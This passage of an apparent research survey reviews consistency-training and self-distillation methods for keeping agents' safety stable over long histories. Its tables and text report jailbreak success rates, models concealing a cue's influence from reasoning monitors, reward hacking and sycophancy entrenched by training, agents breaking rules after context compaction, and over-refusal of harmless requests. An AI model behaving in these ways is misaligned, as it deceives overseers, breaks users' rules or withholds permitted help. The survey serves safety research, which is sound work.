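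Among the other tasks, function calling is closest to an agent's work. Its score rose from 58.0 to 83.7, while the scores for code and database queries rose from 33.2 to 49.4 and from 54.3 to 70.0. The score for summarizing long documents hardly improved, from 13.6 to 14.4. Supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations scored 84.7 on function calling, slightly higher than CCOPD, so that gain didn't depend on distillation.

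The method was less effective on maths for other models. Qwen3-4B's maths score rose only from 55.2 to 56.9, although its average on the other tasks rose from 29.1 to 45.0. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 46.5 to 53.5 on maths and from 27.6 to 36.9 on the other tasks. A larger teacher didn't help. With a 14-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen3-8B reached only 69.9 on multi-turn maths, which suggests that the teacher mainly contributes a familiar way of answering rather than extra knowledge.

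In another test, Lin and colleagues gave the model the complete problem followed by a wrong solution in its own earlier reply. The untrained model's accuracy fell to 33.0%, while the trained model scored 89.3%. When the user offered the wrong answer as a verified hint, the untrained model scored 63.1% and the trained model 88.3%. A model should resist wrong hints in mathematics, but a late message from a user may actually change what an agent is permitted to do, and training that makes a model discount such messages could be harmful. The trained model could still use information from an earlier reply when the task required it, but the researchers checked this in only one controlled test.

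Prompting alone recovered part of the loss. Telling the untrained model to reset and then answer raised multi-turn accuracy to 72.8%, and telling it to wait until it had all the information gave 67.0%. The comparable baseline for safety is repeating the rule just before the decision, which removed the effect of length for GPT-5.5 in the GHOST experiments. Training is more useful when nobody knows in advance which rule will matter.

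CCOPD trains only the final answer, but an agent has to act safely at every step. *MAIGO* (2026) also trains replies in the middle of a conversation. At each turn, the reference context includes the user's messages so far but leaves out the model's earlier replies. Both contexts therefore contain the same information from the user, even when the user hasn't finished providing it. An agent's earlier actions can't be left out as freely, because they may have changed files or sent messages. The short context would have to keep those actions or describe their effects.

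### How small the difference must be

Lin and colleagues also prove that if the KL divergence between the two distributions over complete answers is at most ε, the probability of any event, such as a violation, differs between them by at most √(ε/2). Guaranteeing with this bound that the long-context violation rate is within 0.1 percentage points of the short-context rate would require an ε of at most 0.000002.

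The bound is loose for rare events, but a direct calculation isn't very reassuring. If the short-context violation rate is 0.1%, a reverse KL of 0.02 allows a long-context rate of about 1.2%, twelve times as high. Over many steps, that difference would dominate the total risk. A low consistency loss is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a developer still has to measure violations directly.

### OPSDL: a segment as teacher for the whole document

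*OPSDL* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loss to improve how models work with long documents. The researchers cut one continuous segment from a long document and had the model write a question from that segment alone. The student answers the question with the whole document in its context, and the teacher scores the answer with only the segment in its context. The teacher shares the student's weights throughout training. The method needs no human labels, and the researchers used about 5,000 examples.

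This construction ensures that the short context contains enough information to answer the question, but the rest of the document may still be relevant. For example, a contract's first page may set a deadline that an amendment on page 80 extends, and the segment-only teacher would then train the student to give the old date. Such cases may be rare enough to tolerate for questions about documents. In an agent's history, however, the later change could be the withdrawal of a permission, and the student would then be trained to act as if it still had that permission.

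The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-7B on RULER, a set of synthetic tests of finding and tracking information in long text.

| Tokens | No further training | Supervised fine-tuning | OPSDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 94.3 |
| 32,000 | 89.2 | 82.6 | 87.1 |
| 64,000 | 68.8 | 76.0 | 80.4 |
| 128,000 | 25.1 | 63.8 | 73.8 |

At 128,000 tokens, the score also rose from 46.7 to 80.9 for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 54.0 to 84.3 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The gains were smaller on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about realistic long documents, at 6.4, 2.1 and 3.6 points in order of model size.

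For the 7-billion-parameter model, all of the RULER gain came at 64,000 tokens and above, beyond the 32,000-token window it was originally trained with. Its scores fell slightly at lengths up to 32,000 tokens, and it lost about 1.3 points on average on four general tests with short prompts. OPSDL may have mainly taught the model to read inputs that were previously too long for it. These results are weaker evidence that OPSDL would help an agent that can already read its whole history competently but gives an old rule too little weight.

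### LongPO and SoLoPO: matching through preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a reference model. In Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongPO*, the preferred response y_S comes from the short context and the rejected response y_L from the long one. Leaving out a term for ordinary imitation, the loss for one pair is

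−log σ( β log [π_θ(y_S | ℓ) / π₀(y_S | s)] − β log [π_θ(y_L | ℓ) / π₀(y_L | s)] ),

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how closely the model must stay to the reference.

Ordinary DPO would put the long context ℓ in the denominators as well. That would hold the model near its existing long-context behaviour, which the training is meant to change. LongPO instead compares the model with the reference model's short-context behaviour. Chen and colleagues call this the short-to-long constraint.

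The LongPO experiments used Mistral-7B, with documents of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and segments of up to 32,000. LongPO raised the model's average score on three tasks from ∞Bench, whose inputs exceed 100,000 tokens, from 13.8 to 39.3. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached 30.0 and ordinary DPO reached 25.6. LongPO also preserved the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with short prompts, while both alternatives did worse on short tasks. LongPO may be harder to train at larger sizes, since it did not converge for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models in the OPSDL experiments.

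LongPO treats the short-context response as better without checking whether it is. With violation rates of 1% after short histories and 12% after long ones, both responses would be safe in about 87% of pairs, so training would make a safe response less likely for no safety reason. In about 12% of pairs, the short response would be safe and the long one unsafe, which is the contrast the developer wants. In nearly 1%, the reverse would be true, and training would favor the unsafe response. For safety training, it would make sense to keep only the pairs where the short response is safe and the long one is unsafe.

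Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SoLoPO*, split the task in two. The model generates 32 answers to each question from the short context, and comparison with the known answer determines which are preferred. One part of the loss teaches this preference in the short context. The other aligns the reward that the model implicitly gives an answer in the two contexts:

loss = short-context preference loss + α · | r(s, y) − r(ℓ, y) |,

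where y is the preferred answer and α sets the weight of the alignment. When the method builds on DPO, r(x, y) is β log π_θ(y | x), apart from terms that don't affect training. The researchers prove that a combination of the two parts bounds the preference loss on long contexts from above, assuming that preferred answers are no easier to tell apart in long contexts than in short ones.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions with short contexts of about 1,100 tokens and long ones of about 7,500. With ORPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model, the average score on RULER's question-answering tasks was 65.1, compared with 55.1 for ORPO on long contexts alone and 44.0 before training. The advantage remained at 32,000 tokens, more than four times the average training length, with scores of 57.3 and 45.6. With DPO, however, the average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. LongPO, trained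 on the same data, reached 52.2. Average scores on short tasks hardly changed.

Developers should examine two features of SoLoPO before using it for safety. As written, the alignment term falls whenever the two rewards get closer, even if the short-context reward drops, and only the preference loss counteracts this. The term also covers only the preferred answer, so nothing directly lowers the probability of an unsafe response after a long history. Aligning both the preferred and rejected answers gave lower scores in Sun and colleagues' tests, but those tests measured whether answers were correct, and for a severe hazard the unsafe response may matter more.

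### Tests on safety decisions

CCOPD, OPSDL, LongPO and SoLoPO were all tested on capability, using benchmarks for mathematics, code, database queries, retrieval, summaries and questions about documents. No task included a forbidden action or a permission that the model had to respect. The results make it plausible that a model can carry its short-context behaviour into long contexts, but the same training could affect how well it chooses safe actions differently from how it affects capability.

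Irpan and colleagues tested bias-augmented consistency training on refusals. The short input was a harmful request, and the altered input wrapped the same request in a jailbreak, such as a role-playing scenario. The training made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to comply with jailbreaks, and it worked better than a method that matches internal activations. However, the jailbreaks were written to deceive the model, unlike a long benign history.

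The closest multi-turn tests are in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026). In one, a user rejects the model's answers up to 20 times in a row. Gemma 3 27B's replies grew more distressed in tone, and in some runs the model issued a command that, according to its system prompt, would delete it. The researchers then trained it to respond as it would without the rejections, which reduced the rate of highly distressed replies at turn 20 to almost zero.

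Another of their tests used facts about a historical figure that are harmless one by one but lead the model to adopt that person's identity as they accumulate in the context. Consistency training on facts about Hitler stopped the model from adopting his identity or any of 43 others that were absent from training. But the contexts held at most 32 facts, and the model wasn't working on a task with tools.

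Researchers have also used self-distillation for safety by giving the teacher extra information instead of a shorter history. In *PolicyAlign*, the teacher receives a written policy. In work by Gu and colleagues, it receives the correct verdict on each step. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a frozen teacher safety instructions, chosen by how often they turn the model's unsafe responses into safe ones (the teacher flip rate).

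Before training, a developer could compute a flip rate for shortened histories by having the agent respond to each hazard several times after the long history and several times after the short one. Training should then use only the kinds of hazard to which the agent responds more safely after the short history. This may exclude openly harmful requests, given the results of Sun, Liu and Weng.

No published experiment seems to have trained an agent on matched short and long histories and then counted its violations. Such an experiment could use some of GHOST's matched scenarios as training pairs and hold back the rest for testing.

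## Matching internal activations, and the risks of consistency training

Output matching, the form of consistency training covered so far, compares what a model writes after a short context with what it writes after a long one. A developer can instead compare the model's internal activations. If the model represents a decision the same way in both contexts, it should act the same way.

### What each method compares

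A language model keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares the residual stream itself. Let hₖₜ(x; θ) be the vector at layer k and token t when a model with weights θ reads the input x. For a short context s and a long context ℓ, training minimises

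average over k and t of ‖ hₖₜ(ℓ; θ) − hₖₜ(s; θ₀) ‖²,

where θ₀ is the frozen model before training. The average covers only tokens that both contexts share, and the model's response plays no part in the loss.

Gautam and colleagues developed two variants. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the values mₖₜ inside each MLP, just before the MLP writes its result back to the residual stream:

average over k and t of 1 − cos( mₖₜ(ℓ; θ), mₖₜ(s; θ₀) ).

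The cosine depends on the directions of the two vectors but not their sizes. The MLP weights stay frozen, so training can change only the information that attention brings in.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares where the model looks. For each token, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it reads. If aₖⱼₜ is that set of weights for head j in layer k, training minimises

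average over k, j and t of JSD( aₖⱼₜ(s; θ₀), aₖⱼₜ(ℓ; θ) ).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, so it stays finite even when one distribution gives a token zero probability.

Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching internal states could work. While Gemma 2 2B read a question with a misleading suggestion, they overwrote its internal states with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised this to only 65%, so they trained on all layers.

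### Which tokens line up after a long history

These methods need pairs of matching tokens, which are easy to find when the two inputs differ by one added sentence. But training diverged when Irpan and colleagues tried to match every position, so they matched only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts.

In the cleanup example, where an agent may change a staging database but not production, the shared ending is the release checklist at step 179. The user's rule at step 2 also appears in both contexts, but it comes before the extra history. A token's state depends only on the text up to that token, so the rule's states start out identical in both contexts and there is no difference for training to correct.

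Gautam and colleagues encountered this problem with attacks that supply the first words of the model's reply. The shared prompt comes before those words, so it gave the internal methods almost no training signal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points before training, 50 after ACT, 46 after AttCT and zero after output matching.

Some of the difference between the checklist's states in the two contexts is useful. By step 180, the states may carry information about which tests passed or which files changed, and ACT pushes them towards the states the model would have without those events in its context. AttCT has a similar problem, because an attention head with thousands of extra tokens in context can reproduce its short-context pattern only by giving those tokens no weight, unless the developer rescales the weights over the shared text.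 Output matching is less restrictive, because the model can represent the whole history as long as it responds the same way.

### Results on misleading suggestions and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues compared ACT with output matching on five models. They ran two experiments, one in which a user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and one in which a jailbreak disguised a harmful request. For the jailbreak training, they kept only requests that the model refused when stated directly but answered when disguised, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The table gives percentages before training, after ACT and after output matching, in that order.

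| Model | Resisted the wrong suggestion | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7 | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0 | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0 | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5 | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2 | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 |

The two methods did about equally well against wrong suggestions, but output matching stopped far more jailbreaks. It also made Gemini 2.5 Flash more cautious with harmless requests that look harmful. Averaged over two sets of such requests, the model answered about 94% before training, 88.3% after ACT, and 75.5% after output matching. Using both methods together gave nearly the same results as output matching alone.

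Gautam and colleagues got a different ranking. Averaged over five models, 78% of the effect of misleading cues remained after output matching, compared with 19% after MLPCT, 4% after ACT and 2% after AttCT. Output matching did not reduce jailbreaks. AttCT cut the jailbreak success rate from 35% to 27% on average, but raised it from 6% to 27% for Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training.

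Output matching may have done badly there because the training was too weak. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), the best learning rates for output matching were 10 and 100 times those in Gautam and colleagues' published configurations. At those rates, output matching beat ACT and AttCT on one model and lost to both on the other. Neither approach is clearly better against short misleading cues, and none of these tests involved a long history.

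### Twenty rejections in a row

In one experiment by Gautam and colleagues, a user keeps rejecting the model's answers without giving a reason. This comes closer to a long history because the behaviour develops over many turns. The researchers used 25 ordinary requests and 15 maths puzzles, running each five times, and a judge model scored each reply for distress from 0 to 10. The table shows the percentage of replies at turn 20 that scored at least 5, the average maths score over all turns, and the percentage of runs in which the model issued the self-deletion command.

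| Measure | Before training | Output matching | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High distress, ordinary requests | 62.4 | 0.0 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 88.8 |
| High distress, maths puzzles | 89.3 | 0.0 | 86.7 | 90.7 | 94.7 |
| Average distress score, maths puzzles | 4.50 | 0.54 | 5.31 | 6.11 | 5.87 |
| Deletion command, ordinary requests | 42 | 2 | 45 | 37 | 32 |
| Deletion command, maths puzzles | 47 | 0 | 39 | 43 | 36 |

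Output matching nearly eliminated the distressed replies, while all three internal methods made the model sound more distressed overall. The paper's text overstates how consistent the increase in distress was, because ACT slightly lowered the high-distress rate on maths puzzles at turn 20, and the deletion command became less common in five of the six comparisons for the internal methods. The experiment used only one model, Gemma 3 27B.

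The researchers blame the way they aligned tokens. They matched states over the question, the model's latest answer and the latest rejection, a window with a median length of 612 tokens. But the short context contained only the question, so most of the window had no proper counterpart. An agent with 50,000 tokens of tool results would have a larger version of the same problem, unless the developer matched only the shared ending.

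The comparison also favoured output matching because it trained on 1,868 examples with calm replies as targets. The model wrote those replies in response to the original question, and a second model edited some of them for tone. The internal methods were trained without such replies.

It is unclear whether the calmer model complied with 87% of harmful requests or refused 87% of them, because two tables in the paper label the figure differently.

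### Copying unsafe behaviour

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well in the short context. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested what happens when it doesn't. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs. The table shows the average change in misbehaviour, in percentage points, for two of the methods, with 20 runs per cell.

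| Misbehaviour | ACT | Output matching |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful advice | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Confirming a user's wrong answer | +18.8 | +10.0 |

In Africa and Mani's experiments, ACT reduced the tendency to confirm wrong answers in only 2 of 20 runs. Output matching reduced it in 7 of 20, which could be chance. Irpan and colleagues had found that both methods reduced this tendency, but their models usually behaved well without the misleading cue. Africa and Mani's models already agreed with users systematically, so the models' own responses often contained the fault that the training was meant to remove.

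The large reductions in the first two rows show that consistency training doesn't always preserve a fault. Africa and Mani suggest that it weakens behaviour that varies from one response to the next and strengthens behaviour that stays stable. The effect also depended on the starting model. Among the Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised agreement with wrong answers by 19.8 points in base models but hardly changed it in instruction-tuned ones. Most deployed agents use instruction-tuned models, so the average risk may be smaller than the table implies.

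### Hiding a cue's influence, and rate matching

A model trained by output matching may also stop mentioning a cue that still affects it. The target response comes from a context without the cue, so it never mentions the cue, and training on it makes the model less likely to do so. For an agent, the target would come from a context without most of the history. The agent might then learn to omit an event at step 90 from its written reasoning while still acting on it, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss the event's influence.

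Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, measured this effect in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained both models to resist an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on much harder questions containing six types of cue. When a cue led a model to switch to the wrong answer the cue suggested, the model mentioned the cue much less often after output matching than before. Control models, trained the same way but without cues, showed no such drop.

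Rate matching avoids penalising the mention. It compares only how often the model shows a chosen behaviour in each context. Let T be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if not, p the rate in the context being trained, and p_ref the rate in the reference context. The reward for a response is

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p).

If the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, a response that picks that answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21. Any other response gets +0.14, whatever its reasoning contains. GRPO then trains the model on these rewards.

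On types of cue absent from training, rate matching reduced the switches about as much as output matching for Llama-3.1-8B and more for GPT-OSS-20B. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of those cues, though GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less. Output matching made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to stand by a wrong answer that the researchers had placed in its own earlier turn. That was the only cue spread over several turns, so it was the closest to an agent's history.

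Some of the drop in mentions of the cue could be an artefact. Answers also switch by chance, so if training removes switches that the cue caused, a larger share of the remaining switches would be due to chance, and the model would have less reason to mention the cue when explaining them. But rate matching reduced switches by a similar or greater amount without the same drop in mentions, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation.

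Rate matching needs fewer questions but more computation. Imran and colleagues used 128 responses to each of 64 questions in each of two contexts, 16,384 in total. In a post about the work, *Consistency training while mitigating obfuscation via rate matching* (2026), they estimate that it takes about four times the compute of output matching. They also advise against adding consistency training to standard safety training until researchers understand whether models learn to appear consistent only when tested.

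For an agent, T could be a violation, and the two contexts could be a short and a long history. If violations occur in 1% of short-history runs and 12% of long-history runs, a violation after the long history gets a reward of about −0.10. If the rates are reversed, it gets about +0.11, so training would teach the agent to commit more violations. The method allows the lower of the two rates to be used as the target, which would prevent this. As with other rewards, the agent learns little from very rare violations. If a program can already detect the violation, an ordinary penalty is simpler and keeps working after the two rates match.

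### Ignoring correct cues along with wrong ones

An agent must ignore the length of its history but respond to what the history contains. Gupta and colleagues tested a simpler version of this problem. They trained two small models on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer that was wrong about 80% of the time. The table shows how often, in percent, a wrong suggestion changed an answer that the model would otherwise have got right.

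| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 55.5 |
| Output matching | 11.6 | 35.0 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| Rate matching | 9.1 | 4.2 |

All four methods reduced the influence of wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of correct ones about as much. The researchers compared the two on the same questions, all of which the model got wrong without help. Depending on the method and model, the drop in influence for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. The training objective encourages this, since a model can satisfy it completely by ignoring every suggestion.

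The benefit also depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. In training, it always came first. When it also came first in the test, the methods removed 80% to 100% of its harmful influence. When it came at the end, ACT and AttCT removed less than 10%, and output matching made Llama-3.1-8B slightly worse. Rate matching worked much better in this position on Llama-3.1-8B. Its apparent robustness on Gemma 2 2B came mostly from the model's tendency to answer D, which it did on 54% of questions even without a suggestion.

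The model trained to stay calm under rejection showed a similar weakness. Gautam and colleagues tested it with biographical facts that can lead a model to adopt a harmful persona. Its average alignment score rose from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after.

Gupta and colleagues also found that a few attention heads carry a suggestion's influence to the answer. Resetting those heads to the values they take without the suggestion corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that remained after training. The training seems to have weakened the suggestion's effect without removing the pathway, which may explain why the effect returns at positions the training didn't cover.

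### A warning at step 150

Suppose a tool result at step 150 of the cleanup example reports that last night's backup of staging failed. At step 180 the agent should leave staging alone until someone has fixed the backup. The short context must therefore include the warning, but including it doesn't guarantee that the agent will notice a different warning, in a different place, that training didn't cover.

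One remedy is to add pairs of histories that should lead to different actions, like the matched trajectories Gu and colleagues used to train their guard. For example, the backup could fail in one history and succeed in the other, and the agent should clean up staging only in the second.

The closest test, by Gupta and colleagues, was discouraging. They changed the targets for output matching so that the model learned the right answer when the suggestion was right, and they dropped the other questions where the model's own answer was wrong. Wrong suggestions then influenced the model more than they did after ordinary output matching, and correct suggestions still lost about as much influence as wrong ones. However, a suggested answer contains no evidence of whether it is right, while a report of a failed backup gives an agent a reason to stop. Pairs that differ in a fact like the failed backup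 might therefore work better, though nobody seems to have tried them in consistency training for agents.

Rewarding correct answers directly may also help. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment that used reinforcement learning with suggestions that were right half the time. Those models did not get worse when the suggestion was right. The equivalent for an agent would be to reward the safe action in each history, which requires someone to decide what that action is.

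A better teacher can correct unsafe short-context behaviour, but a more capable model isn't necessarily a better teacher. Africa and Mani replaced up to half the training targets for a model that exploited scoring flaws. Targets from the original, well-behaved model of the same size reduced the misbehaviour more than the misbehaving model's own targets did, while targets from a model almost nine times as large reduced it less. They tested this on methods other than ACT and output matching. In Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, training Gemma 3 4B on responses from the previous Gemma generation cut successful attacks to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% when it was trained on its own responses. However, the model trained on the older generation's responses also answered fewer harmless requests on one of the two tests, 81.9% compared with 92.4%.

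Filtering out unsafe targets takes less work than finding a new teacher. Irpan and colleagues filtered all their jailbreak data, so their results don't show how much the filter contributed. Gautam and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered targets in models that misbehaved in 29% to 40% of responses under one system prompt and almost never without it. Training the models on responses they gave without the prompt brought the misbehaviour close to zero, both with all 200 targets and with only the roughly 126 that passed the filter. The unfiltered targets were already mostly safe, so the filter had little unsafe behaviour to remove. A filter should matter more for an agent that often violates rules even after short histories, but this hasn't been tested.

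The most direct evidence supports varying the position of the extra text. When Gupta and colleagues placed suggestions at four positions during training, output matching also worked for both models when the suggestion came at the end of the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the benefit for suggestions at the start fell by half. Varying the position also did not help the models tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. For an agent, the equivalent would be to vary both the length of the benign history and the step at which a warning appears. Varying only the length could make the agent behave consistently across lengths but leave it equally inattentive to warnings at all of them.

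## Training on shortened histories to save compute

Most of the training methods so far require the model to read long histories, which takes a lot of compute. If a developer replaces an 80,000-token history with a 4,000-token one, the model processes 20 times fewer tokens. Attention layers compare each token with every earlier one, so n tokens need about n²/2 comparisons. The shorter history therefore reduces the number of comparisons from about 3.2 billion to 8 million, a 400-fold reduction.

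### Why a full training run saves less

Attention is only part of the compute, and most of the rest grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so the saving on reading a history is between 20-fold and 400-fold. If attention took half the compute at full length, the saving would be about 38-fold.

Shortening the history doesn't remove the other work in a training run, such as generating new actions, running tools and scoring results. If reading histories took 60% of the compute, reducing that part 38-fold would reduce the run's total compute only 2.4-fold.

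The saving also depends on how many steps of each trajectory the developer trains on. One pass over a full trajectory can train the model on every action in it, because each action's context is the text before it. If the developer shortens the history separately for each step, every step needs its own example. For a 200-step trajectory, 200 examples of 4,000 tokens each total 800,000 tokens, ten times as many as the original. Shortening therefore saves most on late-hazard examples, where the loss covers a single action.

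Summarising also takes compute, because a model must first read the whole history. Reading text takes roughly a third of the compute of training on it. If the summariser is as large as the agent, a summary used only once can therefore cut compute by at most a factor of about three.

### Four substitutes for a long history

A long history can weaken safety because a rule is unusually far from the decision it governs, other text competes with the rule for attention, or the content of the history changes how the agent behaves. Each shortened substitute for the full history preserves some of these difficulties and removes others.

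| Substitute | What it preserves | What it loses | What it can still train against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the recent steps | The latest actions and results, word for word | Early rules, permissions and warnings | Misjudging a hazard that the latest steps reveal |
| A summary of the past | Whatever the summariser includes | Exact wording, and often prohibitions | Mistakes when working from a summary |
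| Markers in place of old tool results | Instructions and the agent's own actions | The contents of files, pages and listings | The influence of the agent's earlier behaviour |
| Distant position numbers on short text | Every word of the short text | All the text that would lie in between | Distance between a rule and a decision |

### Recent steps and summaries

Keeping only the recent steps is the simplest method, but it can make a training example misleading. In the cleanup example, the user allows the agent to change a staging database but not production. The last 20 steps include the release checklist but not this rule, so they don't show why the target action cleans up only staging. Training on this shortened example could teach the agent to avoid production even when the user has allowed changes there.

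*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after their history has been shortened. The agents received a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and worked through harmless turns before getting a request that they could only follow by breaking it. With the rule still in context, none of the seven models broke it. In a comparison of shortening methods, agents broke the rule in 38% of runs when they kept only recent turns and in 26% when they worked from a summary. They never broke it when the shortened history also kept the oldest turn.

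Summaries are especially likely to omit prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions that users gave in real coding sessions before the agent compacted its history. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. In separate tests on programming tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules on average and the tenth omitted 1.93. The summarisation prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

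A summary that omits the rule creates the same misleading example as truncation. A summary that states the rule clearly makes the example valid but easier, because the rule is close to the decision and has little text around it. Neither gives the agent practice in finding a rule among 80,000 tokens. The easier example can still teach the agent to apply the rule, much as training on the LongSafety questions without their contexts produced over 60% of the safety gain.

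Developers can avoid the misleading examples by copying rules word for word into the shortened history. In the main tests, Chen copied the rules after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. The agents also completed 99% of a set of permitted actions, so the copied rules did not make them refuse everything.

### Markers, and the algorithm in *Beyond Task Completion*

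Tool results often take up most of an agent's history, so replacing the old ones with a short marker can save a lot of compute. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) tests a version that keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions. The coding program in Salle and colleagues' experiments also keeps each tool's name and arguments, along with about 40,000 tokens of the most recent results.

Replacing old results with markers saves less than summarizing the history, because the agent's own text stays. If an agent wrote 100 tokens at each of 180 steps, its text would take up 18,000 tokens of an 80,000-token history. Markers would shorten the history to about 20,000 tokens, a fourfold reduction. But if the agent has already broken a rule, the violation stays in the context, so the developer can train the agent to stop. The main danger is losing evidence that matters later, such as a result at step 150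 showing that a backup failed.

Kang and colleagues combine markers with a limited window of recent steps to train agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Before each action, their algorithm builds the context as follows.

1. It keeps the user's instruction and a short description of every earlier action.
2. It keeps the five most recent earlier steps as separate messages, but removes everything from the agent's replies except the action descriptions and tool calls.
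3. When more than three screenshots remain, it replaces the two oldest with the text "This screenshot has been collapsed", and repeats this until at most three are left.

At step 40, the agent has the screenshots from steps 39 and 40. Steps 35 to 38 appear with markers in place of their screenshots, and steps 1 to 34 appear only as action descriptions. If a warning appeared on the screen at step 10, the only trace of it in the context may be a description of the agent closing a window.

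Each step becomes a separate training example, with the loss computed only on that step's response. During reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues divide a trajectory's advantage by its number of steps, so that longer trajectories don't get more weight by producing more examples. They use the same history settings to collect trajectories, train the agent and evaluate it. Their reported comparisons vary the training data but not these settings, so the agent's safety gains can't be attributed to the shortening.

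### Giving short text distant positions

Many language models use rotary position embeddings, which let attention depend on the difference between two tokens' position numbers. *PoSE* (2023) uses this to simulate long inputs with short ones, by splitting a short text into chunks and skipping position numbers between them. In the cleanup example, the user's rule could occupy positions 0 to 1,999 and the release checklist positions 78,000 to 79,999. The model would process only 4,000 tokens, even though the rule and the checklist would be about 78,000 positions apart.

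*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) explains that the aim is to cover both the position numbers and the distances that the model will encounter in longer inputs. *Long Context Alignment with Short Instructions and Synthesized Positions* (2024) applies this idea to instruction tuning. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) puts the gaps in position numbers at the start of each reasoning step, and a developer could likewise put them between an agent's steps.

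*Shuffle the Context* (2026) combines position changes with self-distillation. For a split point s and a skip y, token i gets position

rᵢ = i if i < s, and rᵢ = i + y if i ≥ s.

The model processes the same text with normal and shifted positions, and training brings the two sets of predictions closer together. Both versions contain the same information, so this avoids omitting something important, as a short context might.

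However, changing the positions doesn't add any text to compete with the rule. Suppose one attention head gives a token in the rule a score 8 points higher than every other token. With n other tokens, the share of attention on the rule token is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + n).

The share is about 43% with 4,000 other tokens and 3.6% with 80,000. Training on 4,000 tokens with distant positions would leave it at 43%, so the model would get no practice with the harder 80,000-token case. The method is also less useful for a model that has already trained on long inputs, because that model has encountered those distances before.

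### Compression can weaken refusals

Some systems compress text into vectors. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests when they receive only the vectors. They compressed the requests with ICAE, an encoder that produces a fixed number of vectors, and ARC-Encoder, whose output varies with the length of the text.

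The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused before and after compression. The researchers' own test set contained 156 harmful requests.

| Model | Encoder | Own test set | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8 → 10.9 | 57.5 → 16.5 | 62.7 → 20.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | ICAE | 97.4 → 85.9 | 99.0 → 77.0 | 99.6 → 91.0 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | ARC-Encoder | 20.5 → 9.0 | 28.5 → 23.5 | 42.9 → 31.5 |
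| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Encoder | 96.2 → 36.5 | 84.0 → 47.5 | 93.5 → 70.2 |

Refusals fell in every case. Nguyen and Lin attribute this to encoder training that rewards preserving a text's meaning but not the model's response to it. In the two ICAE models, they found a direction in the internal activations that predicted refusal. After compression, harmful requests that the models had refused as text no longer activated this direction. The ARC-Encoder results are harder to interpret because they had to fine-tune those encoders on instruction data, which could have changed how often the models refused.

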